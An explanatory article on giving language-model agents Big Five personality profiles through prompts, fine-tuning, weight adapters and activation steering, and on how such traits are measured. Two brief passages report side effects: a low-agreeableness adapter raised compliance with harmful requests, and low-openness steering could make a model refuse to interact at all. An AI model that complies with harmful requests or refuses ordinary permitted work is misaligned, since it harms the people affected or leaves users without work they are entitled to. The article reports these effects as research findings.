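# Assigning Big Five personality profiles to language-model agents, and whether the traits carry over

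## The Big Five and the parts of a language-model agent

The Big Five, or OCEAN, model describes human personality by five broad dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists built it to compare people, but developers and researchers now also use it to give language-model agents a character. Such an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and usually a memory, so that it can act over many steps. A developer might specify "high conscientiousness, low extraversion" for an agent that handles bookings, and expect it to check its work and keep its messages short. Studies that test whether agents behave as specified, and for how long, borrow most of their concepts from personality psychology.

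### Where the five dimensions come from

The Big Five dimensions come from ordinary language. Psychologists in this tradition assume that people coin words for the differences between people that matter to them, so a dictionary contains a fairly complete list of traits. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged English dictionary and found almost 18,000 terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's, as John, Naumann and Soto (2008) recount in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*. About 4,500 of these named lasting traits rather than temporary moods, judgements of conduct or physical features. Raymond Cattell cut the 4,500 down to 35 variables in the 1940s, largely because the statistical methods of the time could not handle more.

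The statistical method was factor analysis. It starts from the correlations between many ratings and looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that would account for them. If people who get high ratings for "orderly" mostly get high ratings for "dependable" too, the two words probably share a dimension. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed data from eight samples in 1961 and found five recurrent factors. Lewis Goldberg, who gave the Big Five their name, later had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives and recovered the same five. "Big" refers to breadth, since each dimension sums up a large number of narrower traits. Typical words for the high end of each are:

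- openness: curious, original, artistic, with wide interests
- conscientiousness: orderly, responsible, dependable
- extraversion: talkative, assertive, energetic
- agreeableness: good-natured, cooperative, trustful
- neuroticism: anxious, easily upset (its opposite is emotional stability)

The Big Five scheme has weaknesses. John and colleagues consider the cross-language evidence weakest for the fifth factor, openness, which resembles intellect in German and unconventionality in Dutch. Two teams that started with the same Italian vocabulary found different factors. Reanalyses of several languages also suggest a sixth dimension, honesty-humility, so a developer who cares mainly about an agent's honesty will find no Big Five trait devoted to it.

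### From answers to a score

An inventory is a standard personality questionnaire. A common one is the BFI-2, which Christopher Soto and Oliver John published in 2017. It has 60 short statements, which respondents rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). According to *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts*, a study that used the inventory, the score for each dimension is the average of its 12 statements. The inventory's official page, Colby Personality Lab's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, calls neuroticism "Negative Emotionality" and openness "Open-Mindedness", and divides the five dimensions into 15 narrower facets.

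Some statements are scored in reverse. The item list at UC San Diego includes "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" and "Sometimes behaves irresponsibly", and both measure conscientiousness. Agreement with the second is evidence against the trait, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. A person who marks 5 for the first and 2 for the second contributes a 5 and a 4 to the average. Half of the statements for each BFI-2 dimension are reverse-scored, so someone who marks 5 for all 60 scores exactly 3.0 on every dimension. This prevents a habit of agreeing from being mistaken for a personality trait.

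Psychologists judge an inventory by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is the extent to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. One form of it, internal consistency, is the extent to which the items of a scale rise and fall together. It is often measured with Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect. *The Big Five Personality Traits as Predictors of Negative Emotional States* cites alphas of .79 to .87 for the five scales of an older, 44-item version of the inventory. A related statistic was lower, at .65 to .80, among the Taiwanese university students in that study. Reliability thus depends on who answers as well as on the questions, so an inventory that is reliable for people may not be reliable for a language model.

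Validity is how far a test measures what its makers say it measures. Evidence for it includes agreement with other tests of the same trait and success in predicting behaviour. Researchers also check the factor structure by running a factor analysis on the answers to see whether the items fall into the five groups that the scoring key assumes. An inventory can be reliable without being valid. For example, a program that marks 4 for every statement will repeat its scores perfectly, but the scores won't predict its behaviour. Language models raise a further worry, which Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call construct equivalence in their review *Large language model psychometrics*. "Conscientiousness" may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person, even when both give the same answers. The review treats a trait in a model as a systematic pattern of responses and makes no claim about an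 inner psychological state, and "trait" has the same meaning here.

### Self-reports, ratings by others, and records of behaviour

An inventory yields a self-report. *Personality Data*, a chapter from the psychologist David Funder's textbook, published by W. W. Norton, also describes three other kinds of evidence, which are ratings by people who know the person, facts about the person's life, and direct observation of behaviour. Self-reports are cheap and draw on a great deal of information, because people are present in every situation of their own lives, but people also flatter themselves and have blind spots. Acquaintances can correct for some of this, though each usually sees the person in only one setting. Observed behaviour looks the most objective, but it is expensive to collect and its meaning can be unclear.

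All of these except life outcomes have an obvious counterpart for agents. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, count questionnaire answers as self-reports, a second model's judgement of a dialogue as an informant's rating, and the logs of an agent's steps as behaviour. Behaviour is easier to study in agents than in people, whose actions are sparsely recorded, because agents leave complete logs that researchers can replay. Self-reports are still easy to collect, but an agent that answers an inventory in a fresh session does not remember its earlier work. Unless someone supplies the record, its answers cannot draw on past observations of itself, as a person's do.

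### Whether human traits hold across situations

It would be unfair to expect agents to be more consistent than people, and psychologists argued for decades about how consistent people are. In 1968, Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that behaviour varies too much between situations for broad traits to describe it well. The dispute centred on correlation coefficients, which range from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning that one quantity doesn't help predict the other. According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, from the same textbook, the critics claimed that correlations seldom exceed .30, or at most .40, both between personality and behaviour and between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another.

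The lower figure, a correlation of about 0.30 between a self-reported trait and a matching behaviour in humans, can be compared with correlations found in language models. But the critics offered it as close to an upper limit, and it applies to particular behaviours, not to a person's conduct averaged over months. Some studies of models also don't report correlations. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) counts how often a self-reported trait and a behaviour are related in the direction that human studies predict, with 50 percent expected by chance.

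A correlation of .40 is also larger than it sounds. On a conventional conversion, it lets one correctly predict which of two outcomes will occur 70 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a correlation of .30 and 50 percent for guessing. In 1983, Funder and Daniel Ozer reexamined classic experiments on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, and found effects equivalent to correlations of about .36 to .42. The weak predictive power of traits was therefore not evidence that situations predict behavior strongly.

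Seymour Epstein proposed in 1979 that people vary around different central points, which appear only after averaging over many occasions. William Fleeson developed a way to measure this. His paper *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* summarises studies in which participants carried small electronic devices for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour several times a day on a scale from 1 to 7. On this view, a trait is a distribution of momentary states. The typical participant's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between participants. But a person's average in one week correlated at about .9 with their average in another.

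Both findings can hold at once, and the arithmetic is short. If single occasions correlate at *r*, and the occasions are interchangeable, then averages over *n* of them correlate at

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that only .18 to .33 of the variance in momentary Big Five states is between people, and we use that share as *r*. With five ratings a day for a week, *n* is 35, and the formula gives values between .88 and .95, close to what Fleeson found.

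High stability of this sort doesn't show that a person behaves alike in different settings. One ordinary week contains much the same work, meals and friends as the next, so a person's weekly averages could match even if the person behaved differently at work and at home. *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* describes stable patterns of acting one way in one setting and another way elsewhere, and treats these patterns as part of personality. Similarly, an agent that repeats a single task for a month can be very stable without showing how it would behave on a different task. Cross-task consistency, meaning how far differences between agents on one task recur on others, therefore needs its own test.

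The situation also affects the personality a language model shows. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations as a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, with or without a Big Five trait in its prompt. A second model then rated the personality GPT-5.2 conveyed. For openness, the role accounted for about 42 percent of the variation in ratings and the assigned trait for about 25 percent. For neuroticism, the assigned trait accounted for 93 percent. A developer who prompts a sales agent to be open-minded may therefore find that the sales role affects how open it seems more than the assigned trait does. The study rated only how the agent talked and did not test its other actions.

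### The parts of an agent

Unlike a person, a language-model agent is made of parts that a developer can copy or replace separately, and a "trait" could come from any of them. Suppose an agent called Wren answers email and books customers in for a bicycle repair shop, and it reliably checks the calendar twice before confirming a booking.

At the centre is the underlying model, the trained network with its fixed weights. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and Ye and colleagues write the process as

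*P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎) = *f*(*x*₍<ₜ₎; *θ*).

Here *x*ₜ is the next token, *x*₍<ₜ₎ is all the text before it in the current context, and *θ* stands for the weights. Unless someone alters the network's activations while it runs, a character can affect the model's words only through the weights or the text in the context. If Wren's carefulness is in the weights, it was there before anyone wrote about Wren. Other agents on the same model will tend to share it, and Wren may lose it when the shop changes models.

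The harness is the software around the model. Wren's harness starts Wren every hour, assembles the model's input, and gives it access to email and the calendar. It might also block any confirmation until Wren has opened the calendar twice, which would make a careless model look conscientious to anyone who saw only the bookings. Zhao and colleagues, whose data cover 80 models in 50 harnesses, therefore estimate and subtract the effects of harness and task before attributing any behaviour to a model.

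The persona prompt is the text that describes the character the agent should have. Wren's is in a file called SOUL.md and includes the line "You are careful and reserved." The persona prompt is the most direct place to put a Big Five profile, although developers can also set one by training the model or steering its activations. Anyone can copy the file's description of a trait exactly, but its effect depends on the model.

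Wren also has a memory store outside the model, where it writes notes and later reads them back. In one note, Wren recorded that it had double-booked a Tuesday and should read the calendar twice from now on. The note doesn't name a trait, but it could lead to the same behavior as the persona prompt. Some real systems keep persona and memory in separate files, so a developer can move one without the other.

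Finally, the conversation history is the transcript in the model's current context. Suppose Wren filled in an inventory this morning and described itself as thorough. If those answers are still in the transcript when it handles a booking, it may act thoroughly because the text is there. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) calls this within-session context priming and separates it from common-cause coupling, in which a stable state of the model shapes both the answers and the behaviour. A researcher can tell the two apart by clearing the transcript between the inventory and the task. If the answers and behaviour then no longer match, the transcript was causing the match.

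The boundaries between these parts can shift. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) point out in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* that further training can write information into the weights, and that distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can pass on some learned tendencies. They also expect a change of model to leave most of an agent's stored contents in place but alter how the agent uses them. For example, Wren's new model would find the note about the double-booked Tuesday but might give it more or less weight.

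Watching Wren check the calendar twice isn't enough to tell which part is responsible. An experimenter has to change one part and hold the others fixed. Experiments can test three questions about a Big Five profile. Can a developer set the profile so that the agent's answers and manner change as intended? Does the profile govern what the agent does across tasks that have little in common? Does it carry over when someone copies the agent's memory, replaces its underlying model, or trains another model on its outputs?

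## How a Big Five profile is given to an agent

A developer can write a Big Five profile into the persona prompt, train it into the model's weights, or add it to the model's activations while the model runs. (Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer as it produces a token.) Prompting is the cheapest method and works with any model, whereas the other two need access to the network itself. The method also affects how finely a developer can set a trait and what else changes with it.

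### Profiles written into the prompt

The simplest scheme sets each of the five traits to high or low, which gives 2⁵ = 32 profiles. Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, used all 32 to simulate how news of armed conflict spreads. They gave each profile to four of their 128 agents and asked each agent whether to pass the news on to its neighbours in a network. With so few profiles, a researcher can try every combination. But the scheme has no middle level, and it doesn't distinguish a slightly reserved agent from one that hardly speaks.

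Numeric scales allow intermediate levels of a trait. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, put a number in the prompt for each trait, along with a definition and a description of typical behaviour. Their method, Big5-Scaler, uses scales up to 10, 25, 50 or 100. One version of the prompt describes only the five broad traits, another describes the six narrower facets of each trait, and a third does both.

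*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) uses ordinary adjectives to describe a profile. The list started with Goldberg's 70 bipolar adjectives, such as "silent" versus "talkative". A psychometrician added more to cover the missing facets of the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item inventory, bringing the total to 104. Each adjective can be used alone or with "a bit", "very" or "extremely", which gives four strengths towards each end of a trait. With a neutral midpoint, there are nine levels.

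Suppose the bicycle shop wants Wren to be highly conscientious, quiet, cooperative, calm and slightly more curious than average. In shortened form, the three schemes would express this as follows:

- Binary: "You have high openness, high conscientiousness, low extraversion, high agreeableness and low neuroticism."
- Numeric, out of 100: "Openness (imaginative, curious): 60. Conscientiousness (organised, reliable): 90. Extraversion (outgoing, energetic): 25. Agreeableness (cooperative, kind): 75. Neuroticism (prone to anxiety and anger): 10."
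- Graded adjectives: "You are a bit curious and a bit creative, very responsible and very hardworking, silent and unenergetic, cooperative and altruistic, very easygoing and very emotionally stable."

The binary version labels both Wren's curiosity and its conscientiousness "high", even though Wren is only slightly curious. The adjectives preserve the difference but add other meanings. For example, "silent" is an odd instruction for an agent whose job is to answer email.

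The numeric version looks the most precise, but the model's output may not reflect small differences in the numbers, so a developer probably gains little by writing 63 instead of 60. Cho and Cheong raised one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten while holding the others at 50. Inventory scores mostly rose in proportion, with correlations above .85. For openness in LLaMA3-8B, however, the correlation on one inventory was only .49 with the short descriptions and .82 with the facet descriptions. When Cho and Cheong later simulated conversations, they used the 10-point scale because it reflected the assigned intensities most accurately.

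The adjective scheme also produced graded scores. When the prompt set a single trait, the prompted level and the inventory score had an average rank correlation of at least .80 in eleven of the twelve models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested. Control was weaker when the prompt set all five traits to extremes at once, especially in small models. Traits that the prompt did not mention stayed fairly steady, although conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more than the others.

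### Training on dialogues that show a trait

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *BIG5-CHAT* that many persona prompts contain descriptions from the same questionnaires that researchers later use to test the model. A model told "You are the life of the party" can score high on that item by repeating its prompt. The description also makes little sense for a language model, which doesn't go to parties. Li and colleagues therefore trained models on dialogue that imitates how people with a given trait write.

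They started with 846,304 Facebook posts, each paired with its author's Big Five scores, and converted the scores to "high" or "low". They then fine-tuned five copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on the posts, one for each trait, and used these "experts" to influence a base model as it wrote replies. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every candidate. The method adds the scores of the two models:

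*z* = *z*₀ + *γz*₁.

Here *z*₀ is the base model's score, *z*₁ is the expert's, and *γ* sets the expert's influence. Suppose the reply so far is "I will get back to you", and the base model gives "soon" a score of 2.0 and "tomorrow" 1.5. If the expert for high conscientiousness gives them 0.2 and 1.4, then with *γ* = 1 the totals are 2.2 and 2.9, so "tomorrow", the more definite promise, becomes more likely than "soon".

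For each of 10,000 everyday social scenarios, Li and colleagues generated two replies for each of the five traits, one showing a high level and one a low level, for a total of 100,000 short dialogues. They used these dialogues to train LLaMA-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the reply with the desired level of the trait. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour that reply over its opposite. With both methods, the trained model still received the name and level of the trait in its instructions, so training supplied only part of the trait setting.

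On inventories, training did modestly better than prompting. On a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO, a plain instruction gave the 70B model average scores of 4.9 for high settings and 1.4 for low ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both gave 4.9 and 1.2. Ten example dialogues in the prompt gave only 3.7 and 2.3. In the 8B model, DPO barely separated the high and low settings for neuroticism, with scores of 3.8 and 3.7. Training, particularly supervised fine-tuning, also brought the correlations between traits closer to those in human data.

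The differences were larger on reasoning tests. Without any persona, the 70B model averaged 54.5 across tests of hallucination and of social, mathematical, commonsense and general reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, all ten trait settings scored higher, from 56.9 for low conscientiousness to 61.2 for low neuroticism, so much of the gain probably came from the extra training and not from any trait. After DPO, the averages varied more, from 36.9 for high neuroticism, which is below the original model's average, to 60.2 for low extraversion.

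Li and colleagues conclude that high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion and low neuroticism are associated with better reasoning, which partly matches the pattern in people. The results for plain prompts fit this conclusion less well. On mathematics, prompting the 70B model for high neuroticism cut its score from 59.8 to 29.1, as the conclusion would suggest, but prompting it for low extraversion also cut the score, to 33.4. A shop that prompts Wren to be reserved might want to check that Wren still adds up invoices correctly.

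### Adding and subtracting traits in the weights

BIG5-CHAT offers only high and low settings, one trait at a time. *Persona Cartography*, a July 2026 paper by Luke Baines and colleagues, describes a way to adjust and combine traits after training. The researchers trained ten low-rank adapters (LoRAs), one to amplify and one to suppress each trait. Each adapter is a set of changes to the model's weights. It takes up little space because the changes are the product of two much smaller tables of numbers.

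Training starts from a short "constitution" that states, for example, that the model is high in conscientiousness and does not vary on the other four traits. A second model, the teacher, writes one reply that fits this description and one that does not, and the researchers use the pairs for DPO. They then fine-tune the model on its reflections about itself and its conversations with itself. This second stage trains the model to describe itself as conscientious as well as to answer conscientiously, so a higher score on a personality inventory could reflect either change.

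The arithmetic is simple. If *W* stands for the original weights and Δ*W*₁, Δ*W*₂ and so on for the changes in each adapter, the new weights are

*W*′ = *W* + *s*₁Δ*W*₁ + *s*₂Δ*W*₂ + …

The developer chooses the scales *s*. A scale of 1 applies the full change, 0.5 applies half of it, and −1 subtracts it. For example, the conscientiousness amplifier might change a weight of 0.50 by +0.04, and the extraversion amplifier might change it by +0.02. To make Wren conscientious but reserved, the developer could set the conscientiousness scale to 1 and the extraversion scale to −1, and the weight would become 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.52. The software does the same calculation for every weight that the adapters cover.

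A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so adding two adapters' weights need not add their effects on behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effects did roughly add up. Subtracting the neuroticism amplifier had much the same effect as adding the neuroticism suppressor. Combining a conscientiousness suppressor with an extraversion amplifier brought each of those two traits close to where its own adapter would have put it, but the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

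The adapters also had side effects. When Llama-3.1-8B had one adapter for each trait, its scores on the knowledge test MMLU became much more likely to fall once the adapters' scales added up to more than about 2. Larger models seemed to tolerate a higher total. Lower agreeableness made the model comply with harmful requests more often, perhaps because the constitution defined agreeableness as altruism as well as compliance.

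Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter with a constitution written to leave every trait unchanged, but it still changed the model's behaviour. Its effect on how often the model apologised for errors it had not made was almost as large as the agreeableness amplifier's. Part of an adapter's effect therefore comes from the training procedure, and a researcher who compared it only with the untrained model would wrongly attribute that part to the trait.

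### Steering the activations

A steering vector changes the model's activations without changing its prompt or weights. Researchers make one by averaging the model's activations on text that shows a trait and subtracting the average on text that shows its opposite. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies a version of this method to 240 traits. For each trait, a strong model wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The researchers generated 2,400 responses of each kind, used a 0–100 score to check that the trait differed between them, and took the difference between the average activations. Such vectors can also be used to check training data for unwanted traits.

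While the model generates text, the software adds the vector *v* to the activations *h* at a chosen layer:

*h* ← *h* + *αv*.

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* pushes towards the opposite of the trait. If *α* is too large, the text turns into nonsense.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier studies underrated steering because they tried too few strengths. They built each vector from 1,000 first-person statements, half for the trait and half against it, which they inserted as the model's reply to "Tell me about yourself". The vector is half the difference between the two averages, so a strength of *α* = 1 corresponds to the distance from the midpoint to the average for the trait. They then raised *α* in steps of 1 until the text was no longer fluent.

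GPT-5.1 rated the steered models' answers to questions about what they would do in various situations. Vectors beat a strong prompting method in 11 of 14 models, and combining the two beat either alone in 13. The prompting method did better in two Gemma models, and steering hardly worked in a third. Trait strength was also fairly easy to control. For 89 percent of the steered traits, a straight line accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in scores as *α* rose. These results come from answers of at most 64 tokens, much less than an agent writes in a day.

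Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, reached a less favourable result by another route. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item inventory as each of 406 fictional characters, from Tony Soprano to Lady Mary Crawley, and explain its answers. Next they used the explanations as persona prompts and recorded the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For each trait and layer they fitted a linear regression,

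*s* = *w*ᵀ*a* + *b*,

in which *s* is the trait score, *a* the average activations of characters with that score, and *w* a list of weights. The weights can work as a probe. Multiplying new activations by *w* and adding up the results gives an estimate of the trait. The probes cleanly separated adjectives for the high end of each trait from adjectives for the low end, even though the regression had not used those adjectives.

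The same directions were less useful for steering. Frising and Balcells asked the model to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Their best vector moved the choices from one end to the other as *α* changed, although in jumps. Open-ended answers hardly changed. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the vector had no visible effect even on the forced choices. If that result applies more widely, a vector for extraversion would have little effect on an agent with "careful and reserved" in its SOUL.md.

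Differences in method could explain much of the gap between the two studies. A direction that predicts a trait does not necessarily produce it, as Blas and colleagues found when they compared six kinds of vector. The best kind, a difference of averages, had the strongest effect in about 90 percent of the open-ended comparisons, while none of the vectors from trained probes did in more than about 2 percent. *The Steerable Self* describes a similar contrast in small Llama models, where activation addition raised ratings by about 25 percent but steering along probe directions was unreliable.

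Timing probably matters too. Frising and Balcells added their vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Blas and colleagues added theirs at every token of the answer and got weaker effects when they added it less often. The finding that the prompt overrides the vector is harder to dismiss. Blas and colleagues combined prompts with vectors that pushed in the same direction, so their success does not show which would have the stronger effect if the two conflicted.

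Steering also works less well where a model already has the trait. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports little effect when a score was already extreme, such as 4.2 for agreeableness or 1.6 for neuroticism. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits in two models, vectors for "hyperbolic" and "impolite" raised one model's expression scores by more than 40 points, while vectors for "respectful" and "dependable" did not raise them at all. A vector for dependability may therefore add little to what the model already learned in ordinary training.

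Stronger steering tends to weaken the model's other abilities somewhat. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), which steers through features inside the network, describes diminishing returns and a trade-off with general language ability. In *Beyond Static Personas* (2026), low openness could lead the model to refuse to interact at all. Such a refusal may fit the trait, but it would prevent a booking agent from doing its job.

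### Whether the five directions are independent

A developer who sets several traits needs to know whether changing one affects the other four. Findings from late 2025 and 2026 differ on whether the traits are independent, partly because "independent" can describe either the vectors or the model's behaviour.

Two vectors are orthogonal when they are at right angles, so moving along one involves no movement along the other. Frising and Balcells found that their regression directions for the five traits were approximately orthogonal. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found considerable overlap between vectors they derived from text with high and low trait labels. They worked with Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model of the same size. They removed the overlap mathematically and tested whether this separated the traits in the models' answers to interview questions,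 which GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5.

Making the steering vectors exactly orthogonal did little to separate the traits. In Llama-3-8B, the difference between positive and negative steering for openness was 3.1 points on openness and −3.5 on neuroticism with the original vectors, and 2.9 and −3.0 with orthogonal ones. The orthogonal vectors also made the text less fluent. In the Mistral model, the original neuroticism vector changed neuroticism by only 0.7 points and extraversion by −1.2. The near-orthogonal directions of Frising and Balcells could therefore still produce heavily linked behaviour, which they did not measure across all five traits.

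Blas and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. Their vectors affected the target trait most, but the other four moved with it. The average absolute correlation between the target and the other traits was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma-3-12B. These figures measure how consistently the traits moved together, not how far they moved. The links often differed from those found in people. Human conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness, but only 46 percent of the testable cases had the signs that this pattern predicts. Some of the apparent spillover may come from the judge, if a model that rates an answer as open also tends to rate it as calm.

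Attempts to fix the problem still suggest that it is real. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes training the vectors one after another, each on activations shifted by the earlier vectors. Without this step, the success rate for setting several traits at once dropped significantly. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for pairs of characteristics from characters who scored high on both. Adding the two single vectors reproduced only part of each joint vector. They studied eight functions from Jung's theory rather than the Big Five, but adding the vectors for "careful" and "reserved" might similarly fail to capture everything about a character who is both. For now, it makes sense to measure all five traits after steering any one of them.

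### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in where the setting is stored, how many levels it can take, and which side effects researchers have measured.

| Method | What holds the setting | How finely a developer can set it | Measured side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text in the model's context | Two levels, nine levels or a number | Some movement in other traits; large losses in mathematics for some settings |
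| BIG5-CHAT training | The weights, plus a trait label in the prompt | High or low | Better reasoning scores after supervised fine-tuning; often worse after DPO |
| Trait adapters (LoRAs) | Changes added to the weights | Any scale, including negative ones | Movement in other traits; lower knowledge scores at large scales; changes even from a control adapter |
| Steering vector | Numbers added to the activations during generation | Any strength, with a roughly linear effect until the text breaks down | Movement in other traits; less fluent text; occasional refusals |

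The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the researchers used different models and tests. None of the methods has been shown to change only one trait. Neuroticism was also hard to raise with several methods. Cho and Cheong could not raise it as far as the other traits by prompting an older 7B model, and they suspect that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger. Researchers had similar trouble when they used DPO and steering on 8B models. Neuroticism may be easier to raise in larger models, since a plain instruction raised it to 4.9 in the 70B model in BIG5-CHAT.

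The methods also differ in how easily a developer can transfer them to another agent. A persona prompt is easy to copy, but an adapter is a set of changes to one model's weights, and a steering vector is a direction in one model's activations. A developer who switches to an unrelated model will normally have to make a new adapter or steering vector.

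## Questionnaire scores, by default and after a profile is set

Researchers usually check an assigned personality profile by giving the model a questionnaire and seeing whether its scores change. To interpret the result, they need to know how the model scores without a profile and how much its scores vary for reasons unrelated to personality, such as the order of the questions.

### Early tests of reliability and validity

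Serapio-García and colleagues, whose graded adjectives are one way to prompt for a profile, checked models' questionnaire answers the way psychologists check a new test. Their preprint appeared in 2023, and a journal version followed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, according to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge. The study covers 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The newest is GPT-4o, so the results are dated, but the method is still worth understanding.

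Cronbach's alpha and similar statistics depend on differences between respondents, and a model is only one respondent. The researchers therefore had each model play many different people. Each prompt told the model to match a short self-description, such as "I like to remodel homes". Combining 50 self-descriptions with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the rating scale gave 1,250 simulated respondents. Each rated 419 statements: 300 from the IPIP-NEO, 44 from the older Big Five Inventory (BFI), and 75 from 11 tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity.

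For each statement, the researchers recorded the point on the scale to which the model assigned the highest probability as the next piece of text, rather than letting it answer in its own words. If "4" had a probability of 0.5 and "5" a probability of 0.3, the recorded answer was 4. Each statement had its own prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

Reliability depended heavily on instruction training. PaLM 62B, a base model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, had alphas from −.55 to .67. A negative alpha means that answers to statements about the same trait tended to move in opposite directions. Flan-PaLM 62B, the instruction-trained version, had average alphas in the mid to high .90s. The Llama 2 models showed the same contrast.

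An alpha in the .90s is less impressive for a long inventory than for a short one. Standardised alpha follows the Spearman–Brown formula, applied to statements instead of occasions, so it rises with the number of statements. Each IPIP-NEO scale has 60 statements, so an average correlation of only .24 between them gives an alpha of .95. With nine statements, about the length of a BFI scale, the same correlation would give .74.

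To test validity, Serapio-García and colleagues first checked whether the two inventories agreed. Across the simulated respondents, IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait correlated at .90 on average in GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, and at about zero in the Llama 2 base models. Scores for the same trait should also correlate more strongly than scores for different traits. The researchers wanted an average gap of at least .40, which five of the 12 instruction-trained models reached. The models separated the five traits only partly. GPT-4o's gap was .48, so its score for one trait still had an average absolute correlation of about .42 with its scores for the other four. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, that correlation was about .56.

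The scores also had to correlate with other tests as they do in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with valuing achievement and .73 with valuing conformity. Such correlations were generally stronger in instruction-trained models. They were also stronger in larger models, but less consistently.

All these correlations describe differences between simulated people. A high alpha means that if a model gave a more extraverted answer for the home remodeller than for the aquarium owner on one statement, it usually did so on the other extraversion statements too. A high alpha does not show that the model has a steady score of its own.

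To test whether prompts could set a trait, the researchers combined nine levels of each of the five traits with the 50 self-descriptions and gave the IPIP-NEO with each of the 2,250 resulting prompts. In nearly every model, scores rose in the right order, with strong rank correlations between prompted levels and scores. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the change, so a score that rose steadily from 3.0 to 3.4 over the nine levels would have a rank correlation of 1. The researchers therefore also measured the distance between the median scores at the lowest and highest levels, which can be at most 4 points. Only the larger models separated the two extremes well.

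### What models score without a persona

Without a persona prompt, models tend to describe themselves as agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable. In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026, Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff compared seven models with 70 people. They questioned each model ten times in German, using rating scales and open questions on topics such as hopes for the future and behaviour under stress. According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Chatbots with personality?*, the models scored higher than the people on all three traits, and their profiles were fairly stable over the ten rounds.

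Ten human raters then read the open answers and judged the personality of whoever wrote each one. They scored the models higher than the people on every trait, especially emotional stability, so the pattern also appears outside the rating scales. However, the raters could tell model-written from human-written texts 83 percent of the time, so their expectations of chatbots may have influenced their judgements.

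The models in the Mainz study are old. Two were versions of ChatGPT (3.5 and 4o), two came from Google (Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 2), and the others were Llama-3, Orca 2 and Phi-3. All except Gemini 2.5 came out in 2024 or earlier. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* includes one somewhat newer model, GPT-5. The researchers gave the BFI to three OpenAI models 20 times each and compared the averages with norms from a human sample, all on a scale from 1 to 5:

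| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5's conscientiousness was about 1.6 human standard deviations above the human average, and its neuroticism was about 1.1 below. Openness was also high, while extraversion was close to the human average in the two newer models. Changing the temperature (how randomly tokens are chosen) or the reasoning effort affected the spread of the scores but hardly affected the averages.

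The profile is also more pronounced in larger models. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026). Larger models scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The most likely cause is that developers train models to be helpful, polite and calm, although none of these studies tested that directly.

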